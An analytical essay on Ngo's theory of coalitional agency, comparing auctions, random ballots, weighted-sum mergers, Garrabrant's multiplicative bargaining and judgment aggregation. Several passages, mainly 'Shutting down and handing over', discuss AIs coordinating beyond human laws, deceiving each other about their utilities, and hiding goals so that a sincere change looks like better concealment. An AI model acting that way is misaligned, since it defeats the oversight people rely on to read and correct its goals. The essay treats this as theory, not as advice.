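Ngo borrowed the auction because a rational subagent won't bid more than it expects to receive. (One reader replied that it might do so to mislead its rivals and gain later.) But the auction also gives subagents a reason to bid less than they expect. If the party-loving part promises the true 0.7, it pays 0.7 and gains nothing, whereas if it promises 0.51, it still beats the book and gains 0.19. Oesterheld and colleagues don't claim that honest bidding is best, and their proofs don't need it to be, because they allow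 for so many hypotheses that others will recommend the same party and promise a little more, until the winning promise is close to the truth. Joan may have only one part that wants to give dinner parties, in which case no rival would push its promise up in this way.

She could fix this by making the winner pay the second-highest bid. The party-loving part would then pay 0.5 however far above that it bid, so it would have no reason to hide the true figure, at least on a single evening. The auction's short-sightedness is harder to fix. Oesterheld and colleagues designed their agents to learn which choice brings the most reward in the present round, regardless of later consequences, which is a problem for a coalition that has to keep promises.

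### Drawing one vote from a hat

The auction also needs someone to judge how good the evening was, and Joan's parts may still disagree about that on Sunday morning. After a winter they will know who was right about the boiler, but no comparable test can settle whether friendship matters more than music. Ngo therefore proposes that subagents vote on values. He favours a *random ballot*, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

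Suppose Joan has a week off. Her sociable part has 40% of the votes and wants to visit friends, her musical part has 35% and wants to play the cello, and her thrifty part has 25% and wants to paint the hall. If the option with the most votes wins, the thrifty part should pretend to prefer the cello, assuming it likes that better than an expensive week with friends. If a vote drawn at random decides instead, the thrifty part should vote honestly for the hall, since moving any of its votes elsewhere would make its favourite less likely to win. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any procedure that doesn't use chance will sometimes reward such strategic behaviour, unless it has a dictator or only two possible outcomes.

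Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, had proposed a similar vote for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. In their example, Kira has to choose between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. Of the 100 delegates, 40 represent a theory that counts only human welfare, and they favor the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Another 30 represent a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, and they favor the linguine. Ten represent a theory that counts all animals, and they favor the curry. The other 20 represent a theory that just forbids pork. Few delegates would choose the curry first, but none strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect it to be the compromise.

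Ngo hopes that such bargaining would build coalitions out of smaller coalitions. Suppose Joan's sociable and musical parts each have half the votes, and each gives 10 to its own favourite week and 0 to the other's. A draw that gives each week an even chance is then worth 5 to each part. If both would give 8 to staying at a friend's cottage and bringing the cello, both gain by voting for it.

But bargaining also makes threats worthwhile, as Ngo admits. Suppose the musical part threatens to vote for a cello course in an unheated monastery, which the sociable part values at −20, unless it gets its way. The draw is now worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−20) = −5 to the sociable part, which would rather accept a week of cello at home, worth 0. The musical part gets 10 instead of 8. So bargaining lets the subagents compromise, but Ngo can no longer count on them to vote honestly.

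A random ballot will also sometimes pick an option that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord avoid this by letting the delegates bargain as if chance would decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. They stipulate that the delegates never find out. Ngo assumed in 2024 that subagents understand their situation. If they do, he can't use this method, and Joan would have to hold a real draw and, if nobody compromised, paint the hall during about one holiday in four. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, later proved that, on their measure of welfare, mixing agents in this way can't benefit one without harming another.

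The vote produces a set of probabilities, such as 40% friends, 35% cello and 25% painting. Ngo suggests scoring a plan by how close its outcome comes to these probabilities, and this score could supply the reward that the auction needs. He hasn't yet chosen a measure of closeness or explained how many votes each subagent should get.

### Would bargainers choose this?

Ngo also asks what several expected utility maximisers would agree to if they formed a coalition. They could list what to do in every possible situation, but they can't foresee them all. They could merge into a single maximiser, but Ngo thinks this would protect their separate interests badly, and he gives an example of two agents sharing cakes. So he expects them to bargain over decision procedures, which can deal with situations that nobody thought of. For example, parents who agree that one of them will decide about school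 and the other about money have a way to settle many questions that haven't come up yet.

Ngo's *coalitional agency hypothesis* is that idealised bargaining of this kind would in many cases converge on something like the market, the auction and the vote. If it did, the prices in a coalition's market would be its beliefs, and the result of its vote would be its goals. Ngo uses this to explain how a coalition can have beliefs and goals even though a decision procedure has none.

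He hasn't proved the hypothesis, and calls the work "vague and tentative". He offers as evidence Andrew Critch's work on how agents with different beliefs should share control. Suppose two partners in a café disagree about the weather. One thinks there is an 80% chance of a hot summer and the other thinks 20%. They could share control equally, but both would prefer to bet their control on the weather, so that the first runs the café if the summer is hot and the second runs it if it isn't. They prefer this because each then expects an 80% chance of being in charge.

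This supports the part of the hypothesis about markets, but it gives bargainers no reason to choose an auction for their plans or a random ballot for their values. It also works most simply when the partners know each other's beliefs and goals, while Ngo needs procedures for agents who might lie about them. His paper with Lee and Kondor studies ways of pooling probabilities and doesn't derive the design from bargaining either.

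The result of a vote may also not deserve to be called a goal. Newberry and Ord admit that majority preferences in their parliament can form a cycle. Suppose Joan's three parts have equal votes. The sociable part ranks friends first, then painting, then the cello; the musical part ranks the cello, then friends, then painting; and the thrifty part ranks painting, then the cello, then friends. Two of the three then prefer friends to painting, two prefer painting to the cello, and two prefer the cello to friends. A random ballot turns these majorities into odds of two to one but doesn't remove the cycle, so what Joan seems to want will depend on which options she puts to her subagents.

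### Parts and wholes of the same type

The idea that a mind consists of many agents is old, as Ngo acknowledges. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made it the core of *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky could let the parts differ completely from the whole. His agents are so simple that none needs a mind of its own, and intelligence appears only when many work together. Ngo's larger subagents are as complicated as people, and he needs the same theory to cover both the subagents and the agent they form.

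In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made this requirement more precise. He wants a mathematical theory of *superagents* made of subagents, for cases where it is useful to treat both as agents, such as a corporation and its departments. The theory's objects should represent beliefs and goals in some way and have the same type at every level. The theory should also be able to describe real conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts.

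Kulveit wants a combination of agents to be "the same type" as its parts, just as adding two numbers gives a number that can be added to a third. Checking whether two numbers are equal doesn't work this way, because it gives a yes or a no, which can't be added to anything. His example of a theory that fails this requirement is one in which agents vote and the result is a "contract". A village council's decision to build a bridge can't negotiate with the county over who pays for it, but the council can if it has beliefs and goals of its own.

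Kulveit's demand therefore rules out theories of voting that take people's preferences and return only a winner. It also rules out the simple decision procedures that Ngo begins with. Anna and Beth's rule of taking turns would not count as a larger agent, though their imagined Aunt Margaret might. Kulveit likes active inference because it is an attempt to express everything as roughly one type, belief. He also considered Garrabrant's formalism of Cartesian frames, but found that it represents actions better than beliefs or goals.

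Ngo's full design comes closer to what Kulveit wants. The market among Joan's subagents gives her probabilities and their vote gives her goals. She could bring both to a larger market, auction and vote that she shares with her husband, and the household would then have the same structure as Joan. But Joan wouldn't be honest just because her subagents were. They might unanimously decide that she should falsely tell her husband the boiler is about to explode, so the incentives have to work separately at every level.

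Kulveit also hopes for a theory that can express ideas such as kindness. He says some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their own motives, while he would like his own desires to "trust the whole". Ngo's design mostly describes how subagents influence the agent, and the market, the auction and the vote don't explain how a larger agent changes its subagents' values. According to MATS, Ngo is now also interested in such changes, like those an army makes to the values of its recruits.

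### Liars with an honest machine

One reader of the 2025 post argued that defining coalitional agents as incentive-compatible decision procedures means nothing, because any procedure can become incentive-compatible. In the earlier example, three flatmates average the temperatures they ask for. If the thermostat accepts anything from 10 to 30 degrees, the woman who wants 21 asks for 30, and the other two, who want 18, learn to ask for 12 each. The average is then 18, and nobody can do better by changing her own request.

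Now they buy a machine that asks each of them for her true favourite temperature, works out what she would have requested, and sends that to the thermostat. None of them has a reason to lie to the machine, because it already sends the request that serves her best. The flat is still at 18 degrees, but the procedure is now incentive-compatible. This is an example of the *revelation principle*. Any outcome that people reach by acting strategically under one set of rules could also be reached under another set that gives them a reason to be honest.

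The reader concluded that every coalition trivially fits Ngo's definition, and that many things fit it without being coalitional agents. For example, strangers bidding for a second-hand sofa have reason to bid honestly if the winner pays the second-highest bid, but nobody would call the group an agent.

Ngo could reply that the machine matters, because somebody has to build it, teach it everyone's tricks and persuade the flatmates to trust it with their preferences. The revelation principle ignores this work, but Ngo cares about it, since he wants procedures that agents can set up without knowing everything about each other. But then the difference between coalitions lies in how much of this work they need, not in incentive compatibility as such. The reader suggested defining agency in terms of *transaction costs*, the effort that members spend on haggling, checking up on each other and guarding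 against tricks. The more effort this takes, the less a group acts like one agent. This seems better than Ngo's definition, because it explains what is wrong with a coalition of liars even when they end up at the right temperature.

### Organs, ants and neighbours

Another reader doubted that any theory of agency could be entirely scale-free, and expected the individual to be a special level. Evolution has shaped a person's heart and liver to cooperate because they live or die together, but it has shaped people to compete as well as cooperate because they can prosper separately. Training might also make the individual a special level for AI systems, because developers usually train language models one at a time, on text that individual people wrote. Size matters for groups of people too, since a group whose members all know each other can manage without the bureaucracy that larger groups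 need.

Somebody else made a similar point about what selection allows. Ants in a colony cooperate because selection acts on the whole colony, and companies can plan ten years ahead only if no rival can bankrupt them sooner. But the same person noted that selection alone doesn't explain how millions of people work together to run a country and send rockets to the moon. Cooperation on that scale may require agents intelligent enough to extend their values well beyond the group that selection favoured.

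These observations show that the amount of conflict differs between scales, which is compatible with the same principles applying everywhere. A single theory could account for how closely the members' fates coincide and make different predictions for organs, married couples and neighbours. But Ngo's design is less useful the more closely the members' fates coincide. Two subagents that want exactly the same thing have no reason to lie to each other, so Joan could simply ask them what they think. The objection is therefore stronger against Ngo's account of individual minds than against his hope for a general theory.

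How much it threatens that account depends on what happens within a lifetime. Evolution selects Joan as a whole, but her habits also compete with each other from day to day, and one can grow at the expense of the rest, as happens when people start smoking. Another project Ngo has supervised describes neural circuits using evolutionary models in which selection acts on several levels at once. The argument for putting the conflict inside depends on parts of a brain sometimes gaining by working against the whole, and work of this kind could show whether they do.

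## Whether agents that merge become a single utility maximiser

Joan's subagents would need no market, auction or vote if they could merge into one ordinary expected utility maximiser that served all their interests. We could then predict what it would do without mentioning the subagents. If every good merger ended this way, a composite agent would just be another individual, and a theory of agency would not need coalitions. Ngo thinks that good mergers usually end differently, but several readers of his 2025 post thought he had rejected the maximiser too soon.

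*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* predicted that AI systems will coordinate much more easily than people can, for example by combining their utility functions. They would then not need laws to keep peace among themselves. An AI that lets people shut it down might be at a disadvantage, because it couldn't merge with one that doesn't.

### One cake and two weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members all maximise expected utility. He assumed that the group maximises expected utility too, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that the group agrees with its members whenever they all prefer one option to another or are all indifferent. It follows that the group's utility for any outcome *o* is a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

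U(*o*) = *w*₁U₁(*o*) + *w*₂U₂(*o*) + … + *w*ₙUₙ(*o*).

Each weight measures how much one member counts and stays the same for every outcome. The formula has to be a simple weighted sum because the group and its members all value an even gamble at the average value of its two results, and a more complicated formula would not preserve those averages. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

Ngo tried the formula on two agents, Alice and Bob, who care only about how much cake they get and value every slice equally. If there is one cake and Alice's share is *x*, her utility is *x* and Bob's is 1 − *x*. An agent that gives Alice the weight *w* and Bob the rest will maximise

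*w* × *x* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *x*).

Suppose *w* is 0.6. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.6, halving it scores 0.5 and giving it all to Bob scores 0.4, so Alice gets everything. If *w* is below a half, Bob gets everything. If *w* is exactly a half, every division scores 0.5 and the agent is indifferent between them, so anyone who offered it an extra crumb for favouring Bob could get him the entire cake. Bob won't agree to a *w* above a half, Alice won't agree to one below it, and a *w* of exactly a half guarantees neither of them a share.

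They could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. It values the toss at the average of the two, which is never more than the better one. One reader objected that some maximisers like to gamble. If someone's utility is the square of the money she has, an even chance of $2 or nothing is worth 2 to her, while a certain $1 is worth only 1. Ngo answered that she would still rather have the $2 outright, which is worth 4. He added that whoever loses the toss has a strong reason to break the deal.

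Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish whether Alice and Bob should merge in this way, because it assumes that the group maximises expected utility. They need a reason to accept that assumption.

### Curved and straight frontiers

A reader who goes by the name cousin_it argued that agents who merge should become a single expected utility maximiser. Alice and Bob each expect some utility from a merger. If another merger would give one of them more and the other no less, they should choose that one. So they should end up on the Pareto frontier, and according to cousin_it the mergers that reach it are exactly those that produce an expected utility maximiser. They still have to bargain over which point on the frontier to aim for, but both gain by reaching it.

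Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had proved the mathematical part of this for two players, Alice and Bob, who build a machine to act for them. He assumed that the machine can toss a biased coin once, at the start, to decide which of two policies to follow permanently. If one policy gives Alice 4 and Bob 1, and another gives Alice 1 and Bob 4, then a fair coin gives each of them 2.5 on average, and coins with other biases give the other points on the line between those two results. The set of achievable results is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. At any point on the edge of a convex set, we can draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which no other result has a higher weighted sum.

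If the frontier is curved, this works very well, with no need for a built-in concern for fairness or a coin toss. Suppose, more realistically, that Alice and Bob enjoy each slice less than the one before, so their utilities are √*x* and √(1 − *x*). An agent with equal weights now halves the cake, which gives each of them a utility of about 0.71, and any other division would lower the sum. If Alice has twice Bob's weight, she gets four-fifths of the cake.

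In Ngo's example the frontier is straight, because Alice's gain from each slice of cake equals Bob's loss. A merged agent that weights them equally is therefore indifferent between all divisions, though Alice and Bob may have agreed on a particular one. cousin_it proposed that the new agent first toss a suitably weighted coin and then permanently maximise the winner's utility. It is an ordinary maximiser after the toss, but the agreement as a whole isn't quite utility maximisation, because an agent with equal weights would be indifferent to skipping the toss and giving Bob the cake, while Alice would object.

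cousin_it expected the frontier to be curved for realistic agents, whose preferences are more complicated than a love of cake. It can be straight for other reasons, though. The cryptographer Wei Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined two AIs, one of which is satisfied only if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other only if at least 60% becomes staples. If the paperclip plan has a 90% chance of success and the staple plan 89%, a merged agent with equal weights will put everything into paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this and will refuse to merge. Both might agree to a fair toss, which gives them chances of 45% and 44.5%. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an AI that standard decision theory calls irrational.

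Critch suggested slightly altering the players' utilities so that a straight frontier becomes curved. The players would lose very little by this. He also pointed out that Bob won't help build a machine that ignores him if he can do better alone, even if the machine is on the frontier.

### Whoever is cheaper to feed

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that Ngo had not really imagined valuing every slice equally. If Alice values the hundredth cake as much as the first, she will give up a guaranteed amount of cake for a coin toss between nothing and slightly more than twice that amount. Most people would rather have half a cake than toss a coin for a whole one.

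Suppose Alice and Bob have £12 to spend on cakes. One of them likes a kind that will cost £2 and the other a kind that will cost £3, but they don't know yet which will be which. If they take £6 each, each can buy either three cakes or two, which is 2.5 on average. If they spend it all on whoever turns out to like the cheaper kind, that person gets six, so each expects three. An ordinary maximiser with equal weights would do exactly this. Its indifference between Alice and Bob, which seemed a weakness, lets it spend the money wherever it buys the most cake. One of them will end up with nothing, but when they made the deal, both could expect more cake than from an even split.

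Greenblatt added that if each further cake for the same person takes more resources to produce than the last, the agent will feed both people. If one person can produce more cake than the other, they can negotiate different weights for their utilities and still add them up.

Ngo agreed with all this and admitted that he had phrased the example lazily. His objection was that such deals fail once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. If Bob's cakes cost £3 and Alice's £2, Bob can gain by claiming that his cost £1.90. Ngo wrote that each agent would *overstate* the cost of its cake, but under this rule it helps to understate it, though overstating might help Bob get a bigger weight beforehand. Bob also has a strong reason to leave once he learns that Alice will always be cheaper to feed. And one of Alice's friends could sell the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which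 would lead them to spend Bob's money on feeding her.

Ngo said the standard theory treats these problems as "messy details", while he takes them as a sign that the theory is missing something. Greenblatt had already said he had more sympathy with objections based on imperfect information. By this point they agreed about what ideal bargainers would do and disagreed mainly about how much that matters.

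### A husband with all the power

Ngo's reply to cousin_it also concerned trust. In a marriage, each partner usually makes some of the decisions. Suppose Joan agrees to work the first week of August, and on the same day her husband books a campsite for that week. They lose the deposit, so they are off the frontier. This would never happen if her husband made all their decisions and gave her wishes their proper weight. But once he had that much power, he would have little reason to keep giving her wishes any weight. So both keep some power and accept losing the occasional deposit. Ngo thinks countries accept the waste of democratic competition for much the same reason.

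He therefore considers only mergers that agents can construct from "calls" to existing agents. A program makes a call when it passes a question to another program and uses the answer. Joan and her husband can ask each other to choose, vote or cut a cake, but they can't consult an impartial being who knows what both of them really want, because there isn't one. Ngo concluded that agents in this position need a standard of rationality other than Pareto optimality.

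That may concede too much. Joan and her husband can still use a weighted sum to compare the arrangements open to them, and they should pick one that no other available arrangement beats for both. But being the best available doesn't make an arrangement a maximiser. It may still divide up their decisions, so that they sometimes book the wrong week, which a single agent with the same utilities and all their information wouldn't do.

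Even if the husband is perfectly trustworthy, somebody has to find out what the couple want. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob had square-root utilities and equal weights, and each got half the cake. If Alice says that she enjoys cake twice as much as she does, the effect is the same as doubling her weight, and she gets four-fifths of it. They could prevent this by agreeing that no cake counts as 0 for each of them and a whole cake as 1. But she could then claim to value every slice equally. The agent would maximise *x* + √(1 − *x*) and give her three-quarters of the cake, which raises her true utility from 0.71 to 0.87 and lowers Bob's to 0.5. If Bob tells the same lie, the frontier will appear straight and the agent will be indifferent to how it divides the cake, as in Ngo's example, although both of them still have square-root utilities.

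The reader who raised the revelation principle thought that this confuses outcomes with ways of reaching them. Nobody claims that asking people for their utilities is the way to get the best weighted sum. Under ideal conditions, a market reaches the frontier without any trader reporting their utilities, and the weighted sum only describes where the traders end up. That is correct, but the ideal conditions require that no trader has information the others lack, and Alice does. Critch had listed getting honest reports among the problems he hadn't solved.

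### Shutting down and handing over

AI systems may be able to solve the problem of trust in a way that married couples can't. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Dai compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get their staff to act in the interests of the whole. Two AIs could avoid that difficulty too, by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utilities and handing everything over to it. They would need to check it only once, while building it, which should be easier than checking what program an existing AI is running. Dai thought that any society of AIs might end up merging into one.

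Dai reminded Ngo of a related idea, which Dai called secure joint construction and credited to Tim Freeman. Suppose A wants to convince B that it runs a certain program. A agrees to be replaced by a new machine, and A and B supervise its construction together to make sure it runs that program. A then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down, so it no longer matters what A was running before.

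Ngo replied that this helps only if the program's utilities are explicit. A and B could watch every step in the construction of a large neural network and still not know its utilities. Even if they could read the utilities, A might have changed them on purpose. Suppose A falsely tells B that it should get more cake because it becomes very angry without it. A might then benefit from having itself replaced by a machine that really does become angry. The construction would seem to prove that A had told the truth, so A would get the cake.

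For this reason Dai thought the two sides should base the merger on their real utilities, which they might establish from records of how each AI was trained. A superintelligent AI could probably guess the other's utilities quite well anyway. Ngo doubted this, because the other AI would be equally intelligent and could put as much effort into deceiving the first as the first put into finding out. Its behaviour when it was less intelligent wouldn't settle the matter either, because a sincere change in its goals would look much like it getting better at hiding them.

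Another commenter suggested that AIs might learn to open themselves to inspection whenever the other side does the same. The United States and the Soviet Union are said to have done something similar by knowingly leaving some of each other's spies in place, so that if a flock of geese set off the radar, a spy could report that nobody was attacking. Mutual inspection would help agents that can be read, but Ngo's neural network might be unable to make itself readable.

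Ngo came to think that having readable goals matters more for merging than being an expected utility maximiser. Companies merge fairly easily because they have something close to a stated goal, to make money for their shareholders. Royal marriages helped unite Spain because the interests of a king and queen were much simpler than those of their countries. Dai worries that if simple agents find it easier to join the winning coalition, others will be tempted to simplify themselves before they understand what they want.

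### Multiplying instead of adding

Ngo also complained that Alice and Bob can't build an agent that values fairness between them as long as it has to add up their utilities. Scott Garrabrant thinks that they can multiply them. More exactly, his merged agent works out how much utility each of them can expect and maximises the product (with unequal weights, it raises each expected utility to the power of its weight first). For the cake that Alice and Bob value slice by slice, the product is

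*x* × (1 − *x*).

The product is 0 if either gets the whole cake, 0.09 if Alice gets nine-tenths, and 0.25, its maximum, if they get half each. So the agent has a reason to halve the cake, whereas the sum was the same for every division.

If Alice and Bob toss a coin for the whole cake, each expects half, and the product of their expected shares is again 0.25. Garrabrant's agent therefore prefers the toss to giving either of them the whole cake, a preference an expected utility maximiser can't have. If the agent instead used the product of the shares they actually end up with as its utility, it would be an ordinary maximiser and would still halve this cake. But suppose somebody offered them a cake a tenth larger if they tossed for it. Alice and Bob would both accept, since each would expect 0.55. The agent would refuse, because one of them would get nothing and the product would be 0. This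 version therefore gives up a different part of Harsanyi's theorem, the assumption that the group wants whatever all its members want.

Garrabrant gives up the *independence axiom*. Under this axiom, if you prefer B to A, you should also prefer an 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of B to an 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of A. The same holds for any other C and any other probabilities. *On The Independence Axiom* describes it as the disputed one of the four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility.

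Many individuals break the independence axiom too. They prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, which defends the axiom, acknowledges that such preferences seem rational and are part of the standard objection to it.

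In Garrabrant's example, a married couple has to decide where to spend the rest of their lives. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. Suppose she values Atlanta at 6 and Boston at 4, and he values Atlanta at 2 and Boston at 6. Multiplying their values gives 12 for Atlanta and 24 for Boston, so they choose Boston. Then he learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he values at 20 and she values at 4. They will go there if he gets it, but they still have to decide where to go if he doesn't.

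| If there is no job | She expects | He expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlanta** | 4.4 | 16.4 | 72.2 |
| **Boston** | 4 | 17.2 | 68.8 |

They now choose Atlanta. He has already had an excellent chance of getting what he wants, so it seems fair that she should get her way if the job falls through. But a third option has changed their choice between Atlanta and Boston, and the axiom forbids that.

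The usual argument for the axiom is that people who break it will lose money. If the job falls through, someone could offer to let the couple go to Boston after all for a penny. They prefer Boston to Atlanta when those are the only choices, so they should pay, and they will have paid to undo their own plan. Garrabrant answers that they wouldn't pay because they are updateless, meaning that they still count the good chance the husband had in California after they know it came to nothing. This requires the husband to keep to the plan after he has lost.

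One commenter said that the husband would still be happier in Boston, and that both would be better off if he paid his wife enough to make up for moving there. Garrabrant had deliberately chosen a decision so big that the husband might not be able to compensate her. The same commenter thought that a couple may have good practical reasons for such a rule, but that we shouldn't call it their preference. Garrabrant had asked why the husband can have preferences if the couple can't. He thinks that an individual should treat his own conflicting preferences as the couple treats theirs, so he would presumably see little difference between the two cases.

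Another commenter says the couple can be ordinary maximisers if we describe the outcomes more fully. "Atlanta after a good chance of California" is then a different outcome from "Atlanta", and they can give it a different utility. This answer is neat, but it makes the claim that they maximise expected utility much less interesting. If outcomes can include everything that might have happened instead, almost any choice will maximise the expected value of something.

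### Betting on rain

Alice and Bob have agreed about all the probabilities so far, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. Dai also gave an example in which two AIs disagree. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each try at the lock costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and any other use of the $1 at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each will expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own combination, so it will try. If they merge into an agent that averages their beliefs, it will give each combination a 45% chance, value a try at only 1.35, and spend the $1 on something else. Both AIs can foresee this, so they won't merge.

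Critch found that a merged agent should not average beliefs at all. It should judge what an action will do for Alice by Alice's beliefs, and what it will do for Bob by Bob's. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, developed the theory further. As the agent observes the world, it has to move influence towards whoever predicted its observations better:

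new weight ∝ old weight × probability given to what happened.

Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot and start with equal weight in its decisions. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, and Bob thinks 20%. If it rains, her weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and his to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so she has 80% of the influence and he has 20%. If it stays dry, the shares are reversed. If they make the same forecasts for the next day and it rains both days, Alice's share rises to about 94%.

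The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes's rule for learning from evidence, but here it shifts power. Bob still wants the same things, but the robot does less of what he wants. He accepted this beforehand for the same reason that the café partners would bet their control on the summer. According to Critch, Alice and Bob have to agree to such shifts to reach the frontier, because otherwise there would be another bet that both would like to make.

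Critch used another cake to show how much they can gain. Alice and Bob each value half of it at 20 and the whole at 30, so they would normally share it. But a robot will divide it, and Alice is 90% sure that its sensors will give the cake a red tint, while Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If they bet on the tint, so that she gets the whole cake on red and he gets it on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing. A robot with fixed weights shares the cake if Alice's weight is between a third and two-thirds, and otherwise gives it all to one of them whatever the colour (at exactly a third or two-thirds, either choice is equally good). Critch proved that any such robot is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

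One can still call the betting robot a single maximiser. In his proof, Critch invented a problem in which a hidden coin decides at the start whether Alice's beliefs about the world and her utilities are right, or Bob's are. The robot maximises expected utility in that problem, and its observations are evidence about the coin. Desai and colleagues describe the robot's belief about the coin as its belief about which utility function is "correct".

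But this is a strange individual. Its probabilities belong to neither Alice nor Bob, and how much it cares about Alice getting cake depends on a tint that doesn't affect the taste. Understanding why requires knowing about Alice, Bob and their bet. So even where the mathematics gives a single maximiser, it can be better to explain its behaviour in terms of its members, which supports Ngo on that question.

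The result depends on Alice and Bob each knowing exactly what the other believes and still disagreeing, an assumption Critch calls critical. Usually, if Bob seemed very sure that it would stay dry, Alice would wonder whether he had seen a forecast, and she might give up some influence to find out.

### What a listener need not maximise

cousin_it's argument is sound for agents that know each other's utilities, share their beliefs and can bind the merged agent to what they agreed. If their frontier is curved as well, they should become an ordinary maximiser, and it would be odd to go on calling them a coalition. Two AIs with short, readable programs might meet these conditions. Joan and her husband don't, and neither do her subagents if they are as complicated and as strategic as Ngo believes. The condition about beliefs is different from the others because better inspection doesn't remove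 it. Two perfectly honest agents may still expect different weather, and then fixed weights will usually cost them something.

However, Ngo can't use any of this directly against Nesov, because under Nesov's definition of listening, an agent that listens to other computations needn't maximise expected utility either. Ruth could toss a coin to decide between the reading room and the library's debts because she thinks that fair, and prefer the toss to choosing either herself. If she follows the majority of her advisers and the majority's preferences form a cycle, like those of Joan's three parts, no utility function will describe what she does. Nesov's definition would even let her give her advisers influence according to how well they forecast the weather.

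The failures of the weighted sum therefore count against the narrow view that a good individual agent must be an expected utility maximiser, which Nesov never relied on. If the best agent that Alice and Bob can build isn't an expected utility maximiser, then some good agents aren't. This supports Ngo against what he calls the received view, but it doesn't show that such an agent must contain Alice and Bob, or any other agents.

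## Whether one agent can do what a coalition would endorse

Nesov's argument depends on the claim that an individual can behave as a coalition of the agents she listens to would endorse. Ruth did this with the library money because her advisers happened to agree on a reading room and she followed through and built it. But advisers who are each coherent may have no answer as a group, and a listener who gets an answer may still prefer something else, such as a car park.

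### Three judges and no verdict

Suppose Clara has to decide on her own whether a caterer owes a customer damages. She admires three retired judges and resolves to rule as they would rule together. By law, the caterer is liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it, and not otherwise. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, took a case of this kind from legal scholars. The judges would answer as follows:

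| | Was there a contract? | Was it breached? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First judge** | yes | no | no |
| **Second judge** | no | yes | no |
| **Third judge** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that there was a contract, that the caterer breached it, and that he isn't liable. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. The caterer has to pay if Clara counts the votes on the first two questions and draws the conclusion herself, but not if she counts only the votes on the last question. There is no fact about what the judges would decide together until someone chooses how to combine their votes.

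In another of List and Pettit's cases, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can all bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so each condition has a two-to-one majority, but all three workers oppose buying the guard. An employer who followed the majority on each condition would buy something that none of the workers wanted.

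Methods other than majority voting also have this problem. List and Pettit proved that no method that treats all members alike and all statements alike can work for every combination of consistent opinions the members might hold. In some cases, the group will lack a view on a question, contradict itself, or refuse to accept what follows from its own views.

The proof is short for three judges. If the method treats members alike and statements alike, whether the group accepts a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there were not both. So the group must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept that there were both a contract and a breach, because it has to accept either that statement or its negation.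 That implies there was a contract, which the group did not accept.

Clara can avoid the problem by dropping one of the demands. She could consult only judges who can be arranged in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are together at one end. The majority would then always agree with the middle judge, but she could have consulted that judge alone. Or she could accept only what all three judges accept. That would keep her consistent, but in this case it would leave all three questions open, and she has to rule on something.

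The usual practice is to give some questions priority and let their answers determine the rest. Here the law determines which questions Clara puts first. But List and Pettit point out that nothing about a statement marks it as a premise. A worker who is surer that the guard is a waste of money than that the danger is serious can reasonably conclude that the danger isn't serious.

### Who picks the rule

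Clara's resolution is therefore incomplete until she adds a rule for combining the judges' opinions. Ngo could say that this brings the coalition back in, because the rule determines who votes, on which questions and with what effect, as a constitution does. Clara is still a single agent, but she has had to write a committee's rules for herself, and nobody can predict her rulings without knowing them.

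Nesov could reply that a rule is not an agent, and that Clara can choose it for ordinary reasons of her own. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of being right about the contract and, independently, an 80% chance of being right about the breach. The chance that Clara rules correctly is then:

| | Voting on contract and breach | Voting on liability |
|---|---|---|
| **The caterer is liable** | 80% | 70% |
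| **There was a contract but no breach** | 91% | 93% |

Voting on the contract and the breach catches more of the caterers who should pay, while voting on liability spares slightly more of those who shouldn't. Clara can weigh the two kinds of mistake and pick a rule without a coalition.

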